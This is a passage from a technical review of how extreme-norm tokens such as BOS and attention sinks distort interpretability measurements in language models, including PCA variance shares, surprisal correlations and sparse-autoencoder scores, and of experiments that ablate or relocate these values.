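| Pythia 160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS, one token per sequence accounts for almost the entire effect. Without that token, PC1 explains 3% to 4% of the variance, which is about what chance would produce, since PC1 explains 4% to 5% in untrained copies of Pythia 160M.

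Dropping the first position changes little in Pythia and Qwen because other tokens have extreme values too. Delisle and Tan found tokens with very large norms at 1.4% of positions in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia 1.4B. If the ones in GPT-2 are the first positions, Pythia has about one additional extreme token per sequence, and Qwen has about one for every three sequences.

The most puzzling case is Llama without a BOS, where an ordinary word takes the first position and has extreme values. PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after that position is dropped, so some later tokens must be extreme as well. Dropping the first position lowers the ratio of the variance along PC1 to all other variance from 56 to 10, so the first positions supplied about four fifths of the extreme variance. If the other extreme tokens are about as large, roughly 30 of them among 10,000 would supply the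 rest. The same calculation for Pythia 1.4B gives one extra extreme token per sequence, which matches the count of large norms.

Delisle and Tan do not identify these tokens, but they could be repeated tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a word repeated many times attracts about as much attention as a first token, and that switching off the same few neurons reduces the norms of both.

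One reason to expect this without a BOS is that, when a text opens with the same token twice, the second copy can attend only to itself and to an identical vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. In Llama, position affects only the attention weights, so the second copy has exactly the same residual stream as the first at every layer. WikiText has many such openings because it puts section headings between equals signs, as in "= = Gameplay = =". Adding a BOS gives both copies something different to attend to, and neither is then the first token. This explanation is untested, but it also fits GPT-2, which adds a different vector at each position, so two copies are never identical.

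The Gemma result probably comes from padding, although it looks as if special tokens later in the text were extreme. Delisle and Tan define the first exclusion as dropping position zero of the array. The BOS adds only 78 tokens to Gemma's sample of 128 sequences, so the other 50 sequences were already at the 128-token limit. If the software padded shorter sequences on the left, position zero would hold a BOS in those 50 and padding in the other 78. Dropping it would then leave 78 of the 128 BOS tokens in the sample. Scaling the extreme variance by 78/128 lowers PC1's share from 76.5% to about 66.5%, close to the measured 66.7%.

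A second run with a limit of 512 tokens supports this reading, since no sequence reaches the limit and dropping position zero leaves the share at exactly 70.79%. Delisle and Tan say they padded their main training data on the right, so the problem may affect only this test. If padding is the cause, the BOS is the only token responsible in Gemma 2 2B, which Owen and colleagues also found using a different method.

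### Surprisal

A dominant PC1 matters for linguistic claims only if the extreme tokens also differ in the linguistic variable. Delisle and Tan tested how well PC1 and the norm predict several such variables, including the surprisal of the next token. They fitted a linear regression on one set of articles and measured R² (the share of variance explained) on another. For comparison, they repeated this with projections onto 32 random directions and onto 32 random directions at right angles to PC1.

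| Model | Norm | PC1 | Random direction, 95th percentile | Random direction orthogonal to PC1, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.323 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0.145 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.016 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.013 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
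| Pythia 160M | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| GPT-2 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.005 |

In Llama, the norm predicts surprisal with an R² of 0.318, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. A random direction can predict surprisal just as well, but it predicts almost nothing if it has no PC1 component. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that activation size reflects how hard the next word is to predict.

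The random figures are 95th percentiles, so they describe the better directions in the set, but a typical direction should come close. Any random direction overlaps slightly with PC1, and when PC1 has 97% of the variance, a slight overlap is enough for it to account for most of the variance along that direction. In the median case, about 93% of the variance along a random direction in Llama would come from PC1, so projecting onto an arbitrary direction is mostly a noisy way of measuring PC1.

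The correlation probably comes from the BOS, whose norm the regression pairs with the surprisal of the first word. This is an inference, because Delisle and Tan excluded the first position only when predicting attention to the first token, not when predicting surprisal. But the exclusion test makes another cause unlikely. With the BOS removed, the variance is much smaller, and no direction accounts for more than 2.9% of it. So about 99.9% of the variance along PC1 in the full sample comes from the difference between the BOS and all other tokens, and ordinary tokens could contribute at most about 0.03 to the correlation of 0.56.

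According to the mixture formula, a gap of this kind produces an R² of 0.318 if first words are about six standard deviations more surprising than the average token. That is a large difference, even for words without context, but it is plausible here because lines in WikiText begin with a space or an equals sign, and few ordinary documents do.

The differences between models fit this account. The three Llama and Gemma models at the top of the table are the ones whose tokenizers add a BOS token. In GPT-2, the first position holds a real word, and its norm is paired with the surprisal of the second word, which the model can predict from some context. GPT-2's PC1 is as dominant as Llama's and depends as heavily on the first position, but a surprisal gap of only 1.2 standard deviations is enough to explain its R² of 0.017. So a model can have huge activations at the first token and still show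 almost no spurious correlation with surprisal.

In Llama, regressing surprisal on the full activation vector gives an R² of 0.551, which falls to 0.192 when PC1 is removed. In Pythia 1.4B, removing PC1 lowers R² only from 0.324 to 0.323. Much of the difference between the two models' full-vector results probably comes from recognising the BOS, so those results are not good evidence that Llama's activations contain far more information about surprisal.

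Token position gives a similar result in every model. PC1 predicts the logarithm of position with an R² between 0.17 and 0.26. The sequences average about 76 tokens, and a variable that only marks the first token in a sequence of that length would reach an R² of 0.18.

### Frequency and part of speech

In Pythia 1.4B, Delisle and Tan compared the size of each token's PC1 coefficient with the token's frequency, using 65,535 tokens from 87 articles. The Spearman correlation was −0.62 at the 862 first positions and about +0.55 at all other positions. A reader could conclude that frequent words have smaller activations at the start of a text and larger ones elsewhere.

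The reversal may come from measuring size as the absolute value after subtracting the mean. Extreme tokens pull the mean towards themselves, so nearly all ordinary tokens end up on the other side of it. A larger absolute value then means that an ordinary token is further from the extreme end of PC1, but that a first token is closer to it. If so, the relationship has the same direction in both groups, with frequent tokens lying further from the extreme end.

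Dropping the first positions hardly changes the overall rank correlation. The 95% interval is 0.532 to 0.553 with them and 0.540 to 0.562 without them, a small shift, as expected from removing 1.3% of the ranks. By contrast, a linear fit using PC1 to predict log frequency has an R² of only 0.002, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.04 in magnitude. The two calculations use different samples of articles, so the comparison is imperfect, but the contrast is what one would expect from masking, in which a relationship that is clear in the ranks almost vanishes when extreme values dominate the variance.

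The exclusion test showed that the other positions in Pythia also include extreme tokens. The figure of +0.55 therefore reflects both extreme and ordinary tokens, and an estimate for ordinary tokens alone would require removing those extreme tokens too.

Part of speech can also be confounded with the first position. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) looked for features that respond to particular word classes, using template sentences such as "I saw the cute cat". Some features seemed to respond to pronouns, but "I" was always the first token. When the researchers put "1." in front of every sentence, these features responded to the number instead, so they had been detecting the first position.

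This test keeps every token in the sample and changes which word comes first. It is useful when the first word is always a pronoun and pronouns appear nowhere else, because dropping the first position would then remove every pronoun and leave nothing to compare.

### How PC1 distorts scores for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Researchers hope that each feature represents something meaningful. They usually judge an SAE by its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error of the rebuilt vectors divided by the total variance of the original vectors. They often identify important features by removing each one and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. Delisle and Tan found that tokens with extreme values distort both procedures.

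The first distortion follows from how FVU adds up. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, then

FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

where "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error lying along it. The first term is therefore close to zero, and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

When w₁ is 0.999, the reported score understates the error on the remaining variance by a factor of about 1,000. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models that Delisle and Tan checked.

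| Model | w₁ | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance, by far the best total score in the table, but have the worst score on content. The SAEs for the two Gemma models have the worst total scores but do better on content than those for Qwen, Llama or Pythia 1.4B. Comparing SAEs across models by total FVU therefore mostly ranks the models by how dominant PC1 is.

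The second distortion concerns the important features. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as matched if another SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, the features that matter most to the model were harder to find again than random ones, although one would expect them to be the easiest. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

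The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Let v be the unit vector along PC1 and u any unit vector at right angles to it. Two features could point along

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u and d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

Adding the two features in equal amounts cancels their u parts and leaves only v. The SAE can therefore rebuild a vector av perfectly for any u by giving each feature the coefficient a/(2 cos θ). Different seeds lead to different choices of u, and in practice an SAE spreads PC1 over 38 to 106 such features. These make up about 1% of the dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recur in another run.

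The same algebra explains why these features look so important. The ranking measured the damage from removing a feature, which breaks a cancellation that the SAE had set up. Removing d₋ leaves half of the PC1 component plus an unwanted vector along u of length (a/2) tan θ. Since a can be in the thousands, this vector can be much larger than a normal activation. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature that lies outside PC1, leaving PC1 intact. In four of the most affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

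They also tested the explanation by penalising large coefficients during training. Rebuilding PC1 from slanted features takes a larger total coefficient than using one aligned feature, so the penalty should push different runs towards the same solution. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of matching features in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1%.

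The clearest comparison with and without the first position uses ten SAEs trained on GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan ranked the features by damage at all positions, 5.5% of the top 50 had a match in another run. When they ignored damage at the first position, 70% had one. Both rankings used the same SAEs, so the difference comes entirely from which tokens counted. Training new SAEs without the first position helped less, with 40% of their top 50 matching when the ranking included all positions.

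Across the ten models, sharing among the top features falls as w₁ rises, with a Pearson correlation of −0.93. That correlation depends heavily on the two Gemma models and the smallest Pythia, which have much lower w₁ than the rest. The models with w₁ above 93% show no clear trend, and Llama 3.1 8B has far more sharing than GPT-2 at nearly the same w₁. The experiments on individual models are better evidence than the correlation.

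### Bypassing PC1

Dropping the first position does not solve the problem for Qwen or Pythia, so Delisle and Tan also tried removing PC1 from every token, a method they call PC1 bypass. They subtract each activation's projection onto PC1 and train the SAE on what remains. When they use the SAE inside the model, they add the projection back to preserve the model's extreme values.

In the models where important features had been less reproducible than average, bypass raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Sharing rose from 5.5% to 73% in GPT-2 and from 6% to 99.5% in Qwen. After bypass, ignoring the first position in the ranking made almost no further difference in GPT-2 (65.4% with it and 65.7% without it, in the experiment with ten SAEs), so bypass had already removed that position's influence on the ranking.

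Bypass also reduced the content error in every model, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. The SAEs could use only 64 features per token, and without bypass they used about 63 of those to represent PC1 on tokens with large norms. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions also damaged its predictions 44% less with bypass. Part of the gain could come from the extra number that bypass stores for each token. When Delisle and Tan took away one feature to compensate, 99% of the improvement in content error remained in Qwen, and 68% to 80% remained in the other three models they tested.

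For an existing SAE, they suggest excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features and raises sharing among the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%. In GPT-2, the average damage from removing one of the top 50 features drops from 0.097 to 0.013 nats per prediction (a nat is the unit of surprisal when using natural logarithms), so most of the original 50's apparent importance came from the excluded features.

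The gains don't extend to every use of an SAE. Across the whole dictionary, the share of features that recur remains between 44% and 68%. Accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. Delisle and Tan also had one language model describe the top features and another use the descriptions to predict where those features would be active. The predictions improved for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen but got worse for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Bypass mainly corrects which features the importance ranking selects and, in models where PC1 is very dominant, the reconstruction scores.

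### An erratum on protein models

Protein language models work on chains of amino acids instead of words, but they use the same kinds of boundary tokens. In *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models*, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen (2025) studied how two families of these models, ESM2 and Ankh, represent 1,377 proteins. An earlier version of the paper accidentally included the BOS token in the ESM2 analysis and the end-of-sequence token in the Ankh analysis. They reran the analyses without these tokens, published an erratum and kept the old figures in the appendix, so the two sets of results can be compared. Removing the tokens changed some conclusions but not others.

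The main result that changed was the effective dimension, which estimates how many independent ways the proteins' representations differ in shape. With λₖ as the variance along the k-th direction, it is

(Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

The effective dimension equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and n if n directions share it equally. Removing the boundary tokens raised the effective dimension but didn't change its pattern across layers. It still increased in the early layers and decreased in later ones.

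The way Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen compared proteins explains the direction of the change. For each protein, they drew a smooth curve through the vectors of its amino acids, then compared the shapes of the curves. Each stretch of a curve counts in proportion to its length. A boundary token far from all the amino acids adds one very long stretch to every curve, which makes different proteins look more alike and leaves fewer ways for them to differ. The size of the effective dimension matters in this paper because they compare it with the value for the proteins' physical structures.

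Their other main result, on how well the models preserve the neighbourhoods of amino acids in the folded protein, hardly changed. They linked each amino acid to its nearest neighbours, both in the physical structure and in the model's representation, and counted the links that differed. Like a rank correlation, this method uses only the order of the distances. A distant token is rarely among an amino acid's nearest neighbours, and moving it even further away does not change the links, so it is not surprising that the boundary tokens had little effect.

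### When excluding the suspicious tokens changes nothing

Excluding special tokens can also show that they are not the cause of a suspected distortion. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tried to predict the average vector of each common token at every layer. They replaced the model's attention in each context with its average over a large corpus, then calculated the vectors one layer at a time without using the model's actual activations. This worked well in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 14B, and somewhat less well in Llama 3.1 8B. The predictions were badly wrong in Llama 3.2 3B, where the predicted vectors, measured from their common mean, grew to 4.9 times their true size and had an average cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the true ones.

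The errors arose almost entirely in one early feed-forward block, which multiplied them by 17. Of the 50 tokens whose errors grew most, 43 were newlines, punctuation marks or other tokens at clause boundaries. Some models have massive activations on tokens like these, and attention sinks begin to form at about this depth, so extreme tokens were the obvious possible cause.

Adler and colleagues therefore excluded all newline, whitespace and pure punctuation tokens, 67 of the 1,000 most common, and reran the analysis from the start. The predictions still failed. The vectors grew to 5.2 times their true size, and the average cosine fell slightly, to 0.43. The largest errors now occurred on other common function words, such as "but", "and", "is" and "the". The ten worst tokens accounted for 54% of the squared error, compared with 53% before the exclusion.

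This comparison is less controlled than those of Delisle and Tan. The rerun used a new sample of one million tokens, so the small drop in cosine could be partly due to the different data. The excluded tokens also stayed in the text, and the calculation counted them in one large group of less common tokens. But if the excluded tokens had been the main cause of the errors, the errors should have shrunk substantially, and they did not.

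Other tests in the paper support the negative result. In the coordinates where massive activations occur, the boundary tokens had a median size of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content words, so they were not extreme. Holding the unusually large coordinates at their average values didn't help either. Adler and colleagues traced 95% of the excess error to about 25 of the 8,192 units in the feed-forward block. Small mistakes in the predicted vectors of common tokens pushed these units into a range where they respond very differently. Why this happens in Llama 3.2 3B but not in the other models remains unexplained.

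Without the rerun, the list of the 50 worst tokens would have seemed fairly convincing evidence that extreme values were the cause. Newlines and punctuation do have extreme values in some models, but they are also among the most common tokens in text, and their frequency seems to explain why they were on this list.

### Excluding a token from the sample or from the input

An analyst can leave a BOS token out of the statistics or prevent the tokenizer from adding it. Leaving it out of the statistics doesn't change the vectors of later tokens, because the BOS is still in the input and they can still attend to it. If the tokenizer doesn't add it, the model computes different vectors for all of them.

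Leaving the BOS out of the sample and leaving it out of the input can have opposite effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving it out of the sample lowers PC1's share of the variance to 3%, whereas leaving it out of the input raises the share to 98%. In Gemma 2 2B, leaving it out of the input lowers the share to 9%. Barbero and colleagues produced a similar contrast in small models by varying only whether a BOS always came first in training. Removing the BOS from the input can also change the linguistic variable, surprisal, as well as the norms, because Owen and colleagues found that all the Gemma models they tested predicted text less well without it.

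Even when the input stays the same, a change in the result after excluding tokens doesn't show which of their properties caused it. A first token has an extreme norm, an unusual position and often an unusual surprisal, and excluding it removes all three at once. This hardly matters for the share of variance along PC1, which is calculated only from the activations. But a correlation with surprisal or frequency depends on both the size of the activation and how unusual the token is, and excluding first positions changes the set of words as well as narrowing the range of norms.

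A result that stays the same after special tokens are removed is reassuring only if no other extreme tokens remain. Qwen's PC1 barely changes when the first position is removed, but extreme values dominate it as much as before. The same could easily happen with Llama 2 7B, because Oh and colleagues found that its first full stop keeps its extreme values when a BOS is added. Dropping only the BOS therefore leaves an extreme token in every text that contains a full stop.

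## Experiments that change the extreme values inside the model

Unlike an exclusion test, an intervention changes the extreme value while the model is running, so the change carries through to every later layer. Researchers can then see whether the model's predictions get worse, which they cannot determine from recorded activations alone.

### Removing the extreme value from the BOS token

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used an intervention to test the practical side of their theorem about one very long vector. They cancelled the feed-forward block's output for the BOS token alone, at the layers where its norm jumps, so that its update became

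new vector = old vector + attention output

In Llama 3 8B, doing this in the first layer was enough. The BOS norm stayed within about twice the norm of other tokens, whereas it is normally at least a hundred times larger. The entropy of the matrix stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, the share of attention heads that give the BOS token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero.

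Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give these entropy values in bits, but several of their plots show normalised entropy, which is a fraction of the maximum. An entropy of half a bit would mean that at least 89% of the total still lay along one direction, so the ablation would have left most of the compression in place. A normalised value of 0.5 in a text of 128 tokens would be 3.5 bits, the entropy of about 11 directions with equal shares. They describe the result as decompression, which fits the normalised reading much better.

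The ablation is also fairly blunt, because it removes everything the block adds to the BOS token, including ordinary values. Oh and colleagues place the jump in this model in the second layer, so cancelling the first layer's output may have removed the trigger for the extreme value rather than the value itself. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a much narrower change in Llama 3.2 1B by varying one coordinate of the first token's vector, just before the block that writes the massive activations. Lowering the coordinate from its normal value of 8.81 to as low as −2.5 made no difference. At −7.5 and below, the massive activations disappeared and the attention sink in the next layer roughly halved, with the first token's average share of attention falling from 0.89 to about 0.46.

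Unlike Llama 3 8B, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B write their extreme values in more than one stage, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to ablate every stage to eliminate the compression. An earlier version of their paper reported that ablation removed the compression in Pythia 410M but not the sinks. The later version ablates four layers of that model and still lists sinks that survive decompression as an exception in some models. When they capped the largest value in Pythia's BOS vector at lower and lower limits, the entropy rose and the sinks generally weakened, but the sinks changed less regularly than the entropy.

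Sinks can also persist when the extreme values shrink, as happened in the models with altered architectures. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a further pilot experiment in which changing how layers combine earlier outputs cut the average largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

### How much of the "compression" describes the text

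Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as a stage of processing. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for the next prediction. Part of their evidence is a Pearson correlation between BOS norm and entropy of −0.9 ± 0.18 (standard deviation across models).

This correlation also has a leverage problem. It is calculated between the layer-to-layer changes in BOS norm and in entropy. In a typical model the BOS norm jumps at one or two early layers, drops near the end, and barely moves in between, so a few layers have nearly all the leverage. The coefficient mostly reflects the fall in entropy at the layer where the norm jumps. Llama 3 8B is an extreme outlier in this analysis because its BOS norm is large in almost every layer, which leaves little change to correlate. The same calculation for BOS norm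 and the sink rate one layer later gives 0.58 ± 0.25.

The correlation also can't show that the text itself becomes compressed, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a BOS vector with a large enough norm lowers the entropy whatever happens to the other tokens. They found that the BOS norm accounts for nearly all of the effect in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, as it does in Pythia 410M.

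Two more of their findings also suggest that the entropy depends mainly on the BOS token. First, the curves look very similar for maths problems, source code and web text, and in Pythia 410M the drop always comes at layer 5. They take this as evidence that their account is general, but one would also expect it from a measure that depends mainly on BOS, because the BOS vector is nearly the same in every text. Second, the entropy rises again in late layers as the norms of the other tokens grow and the BOS norm goes from over 1,000 times theirs to less than 10 times. This change in relative length would raise the entropy even if no token's vector changed direction.

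The direct test would be to recompute the entropy of the intact model's vectors, leaving out the BOS token's vector. The ablation can't replace this test because it also removes the sinks, which changes how the other tokens mix and therefore their vectors. The closest available evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who found that PC1 lost its dominance in Llama 3.1 8B once they excluded the first position. In Qwen3 8B, they excluded the 0.8% of tokens whose norms exceeded five times the median, and PC1's share of the variance at an early layer fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean, so both tests miss any direction that all tokens share, and the entropy of the raw vectors could still be somewhat low. But neither result is evidence that ordinary tokens vary mainly along one direction in the middle layers.

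Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also connect compression with usefulness, because simple classifiers trained on a model's activations tend to work best at 25% to 75% of its depth, where the entropy is lowest. Delisle and Tan's results cast doubt on this connection. Removing PC1, the direction responsible for the low entropy, barely changed their classifiers' average accuracy on four text-classification tasks. Accuracy went from 86.41% to 86.40% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.20% to 86.27% in Qwen 2.5 7B. PC1 alone gave 38% to 40% in the eight models tested, compared with about 35% for guessing if all classes were equally common. The extreme value could still help indirectly by creating sinks that limit mixing, but then the benefit would be in the vectors of the ordinary tokens.

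### Deleting PC1 or replacing it with an average

Delisle and Tan also measured how much the models' predictions depend on PC1. They changed every token's residual stream at a middle layer and recorded the loss, which is the average surprisal per token in nats. In one version, which they call deletion, they replaced each token's PC1 coordinate with the average over all tokens. In another, they replaced it with the average for that position in the text. The last column below gives the share of the increase in loss from deletion that using the position average avoids.

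| Model | Unchanged | PC1 deleted | Position average | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 98% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 68% |
| Pythia 160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 65% |
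| Pythia 6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 26% |

Deleting the coordinate in Llama adds 2.01 nats to the loss, so the model gives the correct next token about one seventh of its former probability on average. Replacing the coordinate with its average at each position returns the loss to exactly 2.600. The model's predictions depend on the coordinate being huge at position 0 and small elsewhere, but not measurably on how it varies between texts at the same position.

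The models in the table fall into the same two groups as in the exclusion tests. The position average avoids at least 98% of the damage in Llama, GPT-2 and Gemma, but less in Qwen and Pythia, which also have extreme tokens at varying places later in the text. In those two models, the average for a later position such as 40 mixes a few extreme values with many ordinary ones, so it is wrong for both kinds of token.

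The deletion figures probably overstate how much the models need the extreme values, because using the overall average also moves the ordinary tokens. If a share p of the tokens is extreme and PC1 has a share w₁ of the variance, each ordinary token moves by about

√[w₁p / ((1 − w₁)(1 − p))]

times the typical size of the variation outside PC1. This comes to about 0.6 in Llama and 4 in Qwen. So in Qwen, deletion takes the extreme values away from a few tokens and gives all the others an unusually large one. Part of the 1.86 nats of damage that remain with the position average could have the same cause.

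Another of their experiments avoids this problem by removing PC1 from the output of an early feed-forward block, before the extreme value exists. In Llama, removing it from the second layer's output raised the loss from 2.600 to 10.910, close to the 11.8 that would result from guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Removing a random direction at right angles to PC1 had no effect. In Qwen, removing PC1 raised the loss from 2.579 to 10.111. Both models depend on what these blocks add along PC1.

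Delisle and Tan then put the original PC1 coordinate back at the middle layer. The loss hardly improved in Llama (10.819) and got slightly worse in Qwen (10.381), so the layers in between must already have introduced errors in other directions. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, removing PC1 from either of the two blocks tested changed the loss by less than 0.02. These models still depend on the extreme value, since deleting it at the middle layer harmed them. Several blocks probably contribute to it, which would fit Owen and colleagues' finding that the values climb gradually in Gemma 2 2B.

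*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) found a similar dependence in Llama 2 7B. A single input direction makes the second layer's feed-forward block produce a very large output. Removing that direction from the block's input eliminated the high norms, but the model then wrote random text.

### Position and token content

The position average works when an extreme value depends only on a token's position, which seems to be the case in GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) zeroed the first token's embedding, the vector that identifies the token, before the model added its position signal, and the attention sink remained. Disrupting the position signal's route through the model greatly weakened the sink. Zeroing the weights through which attention reads the three massive-activation coordinates also weakened it, while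 zeroing the weights for three random coordinates had almost no effect.

Llama 2 7B produces extreme values in two ways, one that depends on a token's position and one that depends on the token itself. Almost any vocabulary item gets a high norm in first position, and Wang and colleagues found that even random vectors matching no token have higher norms there than ordinary later tokens. When they removed all the attention blocks, few items still had high norms, and the top five included the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the BOS marker. This suggests that the first-position effect requires attention, while these delimiters can produce extreme values without it.

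Both routes produce nearly the same vector. Wang and colleagues collected all the high-norm vectors from 1,000 rows of Wikipedia text, across layers and positions. The average angle between two of these vectors was 3.1 degrees in Llama 2 7B, 1.0 degree in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 8.0 degrees in Pythia 160M.

In Qwen, the damage that remains with the position average suggests that the model depends on the right later tokens having the extreme value, not only on position. This isn't evidence that the value varies with the meaning of those tokens, because a fixed value that appears at different places in different texts would produce the same result. The small angles are consistent with a fixed value, although angles don't measure length. One could test whether the value is fixed or varies with meaning by replacing the PC1 coordinate of every extreme token with the average over extreme tokens only,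 and leaving the ordinary tokens unchanged.

### Models that learn to work without extreme norms

Intervening on a trained model gives its later layers inputs they never received in training. A large loss after the intervention shows that this model relies on the value, but another model, or the same model after more training, might not need it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that this is possible by training models with far smaller activations and nearly the same perplexity.

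In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on models that had already finished training. GPT-2 uses a normalisation called LayerNorm, which divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates. They replaced this standard deviation with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and continued training for 300 to 800 steps so that the model could adapt. A vector ten times longer than the rest therefore stays ten times longer when it enters a block.

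The adapted GPT-2 Medium keeps the first token's norm at about 300 to 500 in every layer, whereas the norm reaches 3,600 in the versions with LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues trained the adapted model with a penalty on differences between token norms, which could by itself explain the change, but they saw the same change without the penalty. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, the adapted models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm, on a test set that excluded symbols missing from the training text.

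The attention sinks mostly remained. The share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, while the norm of that token's vector fell by a factor of seven or more. So GPT-2 can detect the first position and use it as a sink without making its vector exceptionally long.

The models without LayerNorm would be a good place to test a suspicious correlation between norm and surprisal, because the first token stays in the sample but loses most of its leverage. The comparison would not be perfectly clean, because these models are overconfident and their surprisals change too. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's predictions, for example, falls from 2.86 to 2.53.

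Sinks may still be worth keeping. Shi and colleagues found that completely removing them made their models worse, whereas moderately weakening them improved the results.

### Registers in vision models

Researchers can keep a vision model's extreme values but move them to where they do no harm. The image model DINOv2 cuts each picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. A few patches, mostly in plain background areas, have very large norms, and earlier research found that the model reuses them for internal computation. A register is an extra token with no image content that the model can use for this computation instead.

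Delisle and Tan measured the patches after the same layer with and without registers. In the standard model, the largest patch norm was 57 times the median, and PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance. In a version trained with four registers, the largest norm was 1.7 times the median, and PC1 accounted for 4%. They also added a register to the standard model without retraining it and redirected the output of selected neurons to that register. PC1's share again fell to 4% when they redirected 50 neurons, but was still 76% when they redirected two.

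The measurement covers only the patches, not the registers, so the drop from 96% to 4% doesn't mean that the model has stopped using extreme values. In the version without retraining, the intervention deliberately moves the output responsible for them to a token outside the sample. The BOS token in Llama plays much the same role. It has a known position and no text content, so an analyst can exclude it without losing any text.

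### Both a nuisance and a working part

The exclusion tests suggest that the extreme values distort measurements by hiding patterns in the other tokens. The interventions suggest that the models also need these values, since Llama and Qwen fail almost completely without them. In Llama 3.1 8B, both are true of the BOS token's PC1 coordinate. It accounts for nearly all of the variance along PC1, and deleting PC1 increases the model's loss by 2 nats per token. However, replacing the coordinate with a constant for each position does not increase the loss.

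These extreme values resemble the intercept in a regression, which is the same for every case. Removing the intercept can make the predictions badly wrong, but it can't explain why one case differs from another. Sun, Canziani and colleagues similarly describe massive activations as implicit parameters of the model. Including them in a per-token correlation means treating a parameter as a measurement of the text. The model's need for these values is therefore no evidence that the correlation of 0.56 between norm and surprisal in Llama is informative about surprise. A misleading correlation also doesn't mean that the values are safe to remove from the model.

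In Qwen and Pythia, the two views are harder to separate because the positions of extreme tokens depend on the text. If those tokens tend to precede surprising words, a correlation between norm and surprisal would partly reflect a real pattern in where the model produces extreme values. Showing that activations grow with surprisal would still require a relationship between the two among the ordinary tokens.

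## Corpus studies that correlate model internals with frequency, surprisal and reading times

Most published correlations between a model's internals and its text come from corpus studies of unmodified models. A high correlation in such a study could mean that a few extreme tokens produce it, that a shared cause such as word frequency or position in the text influences both variables, or that the internal value really depends on the property of the text. Leaving out the extreme tokens shows whether they produced the correlation, but a correlation due to a shared cause would remain.

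### Outlier dimensions and frequency in BERT

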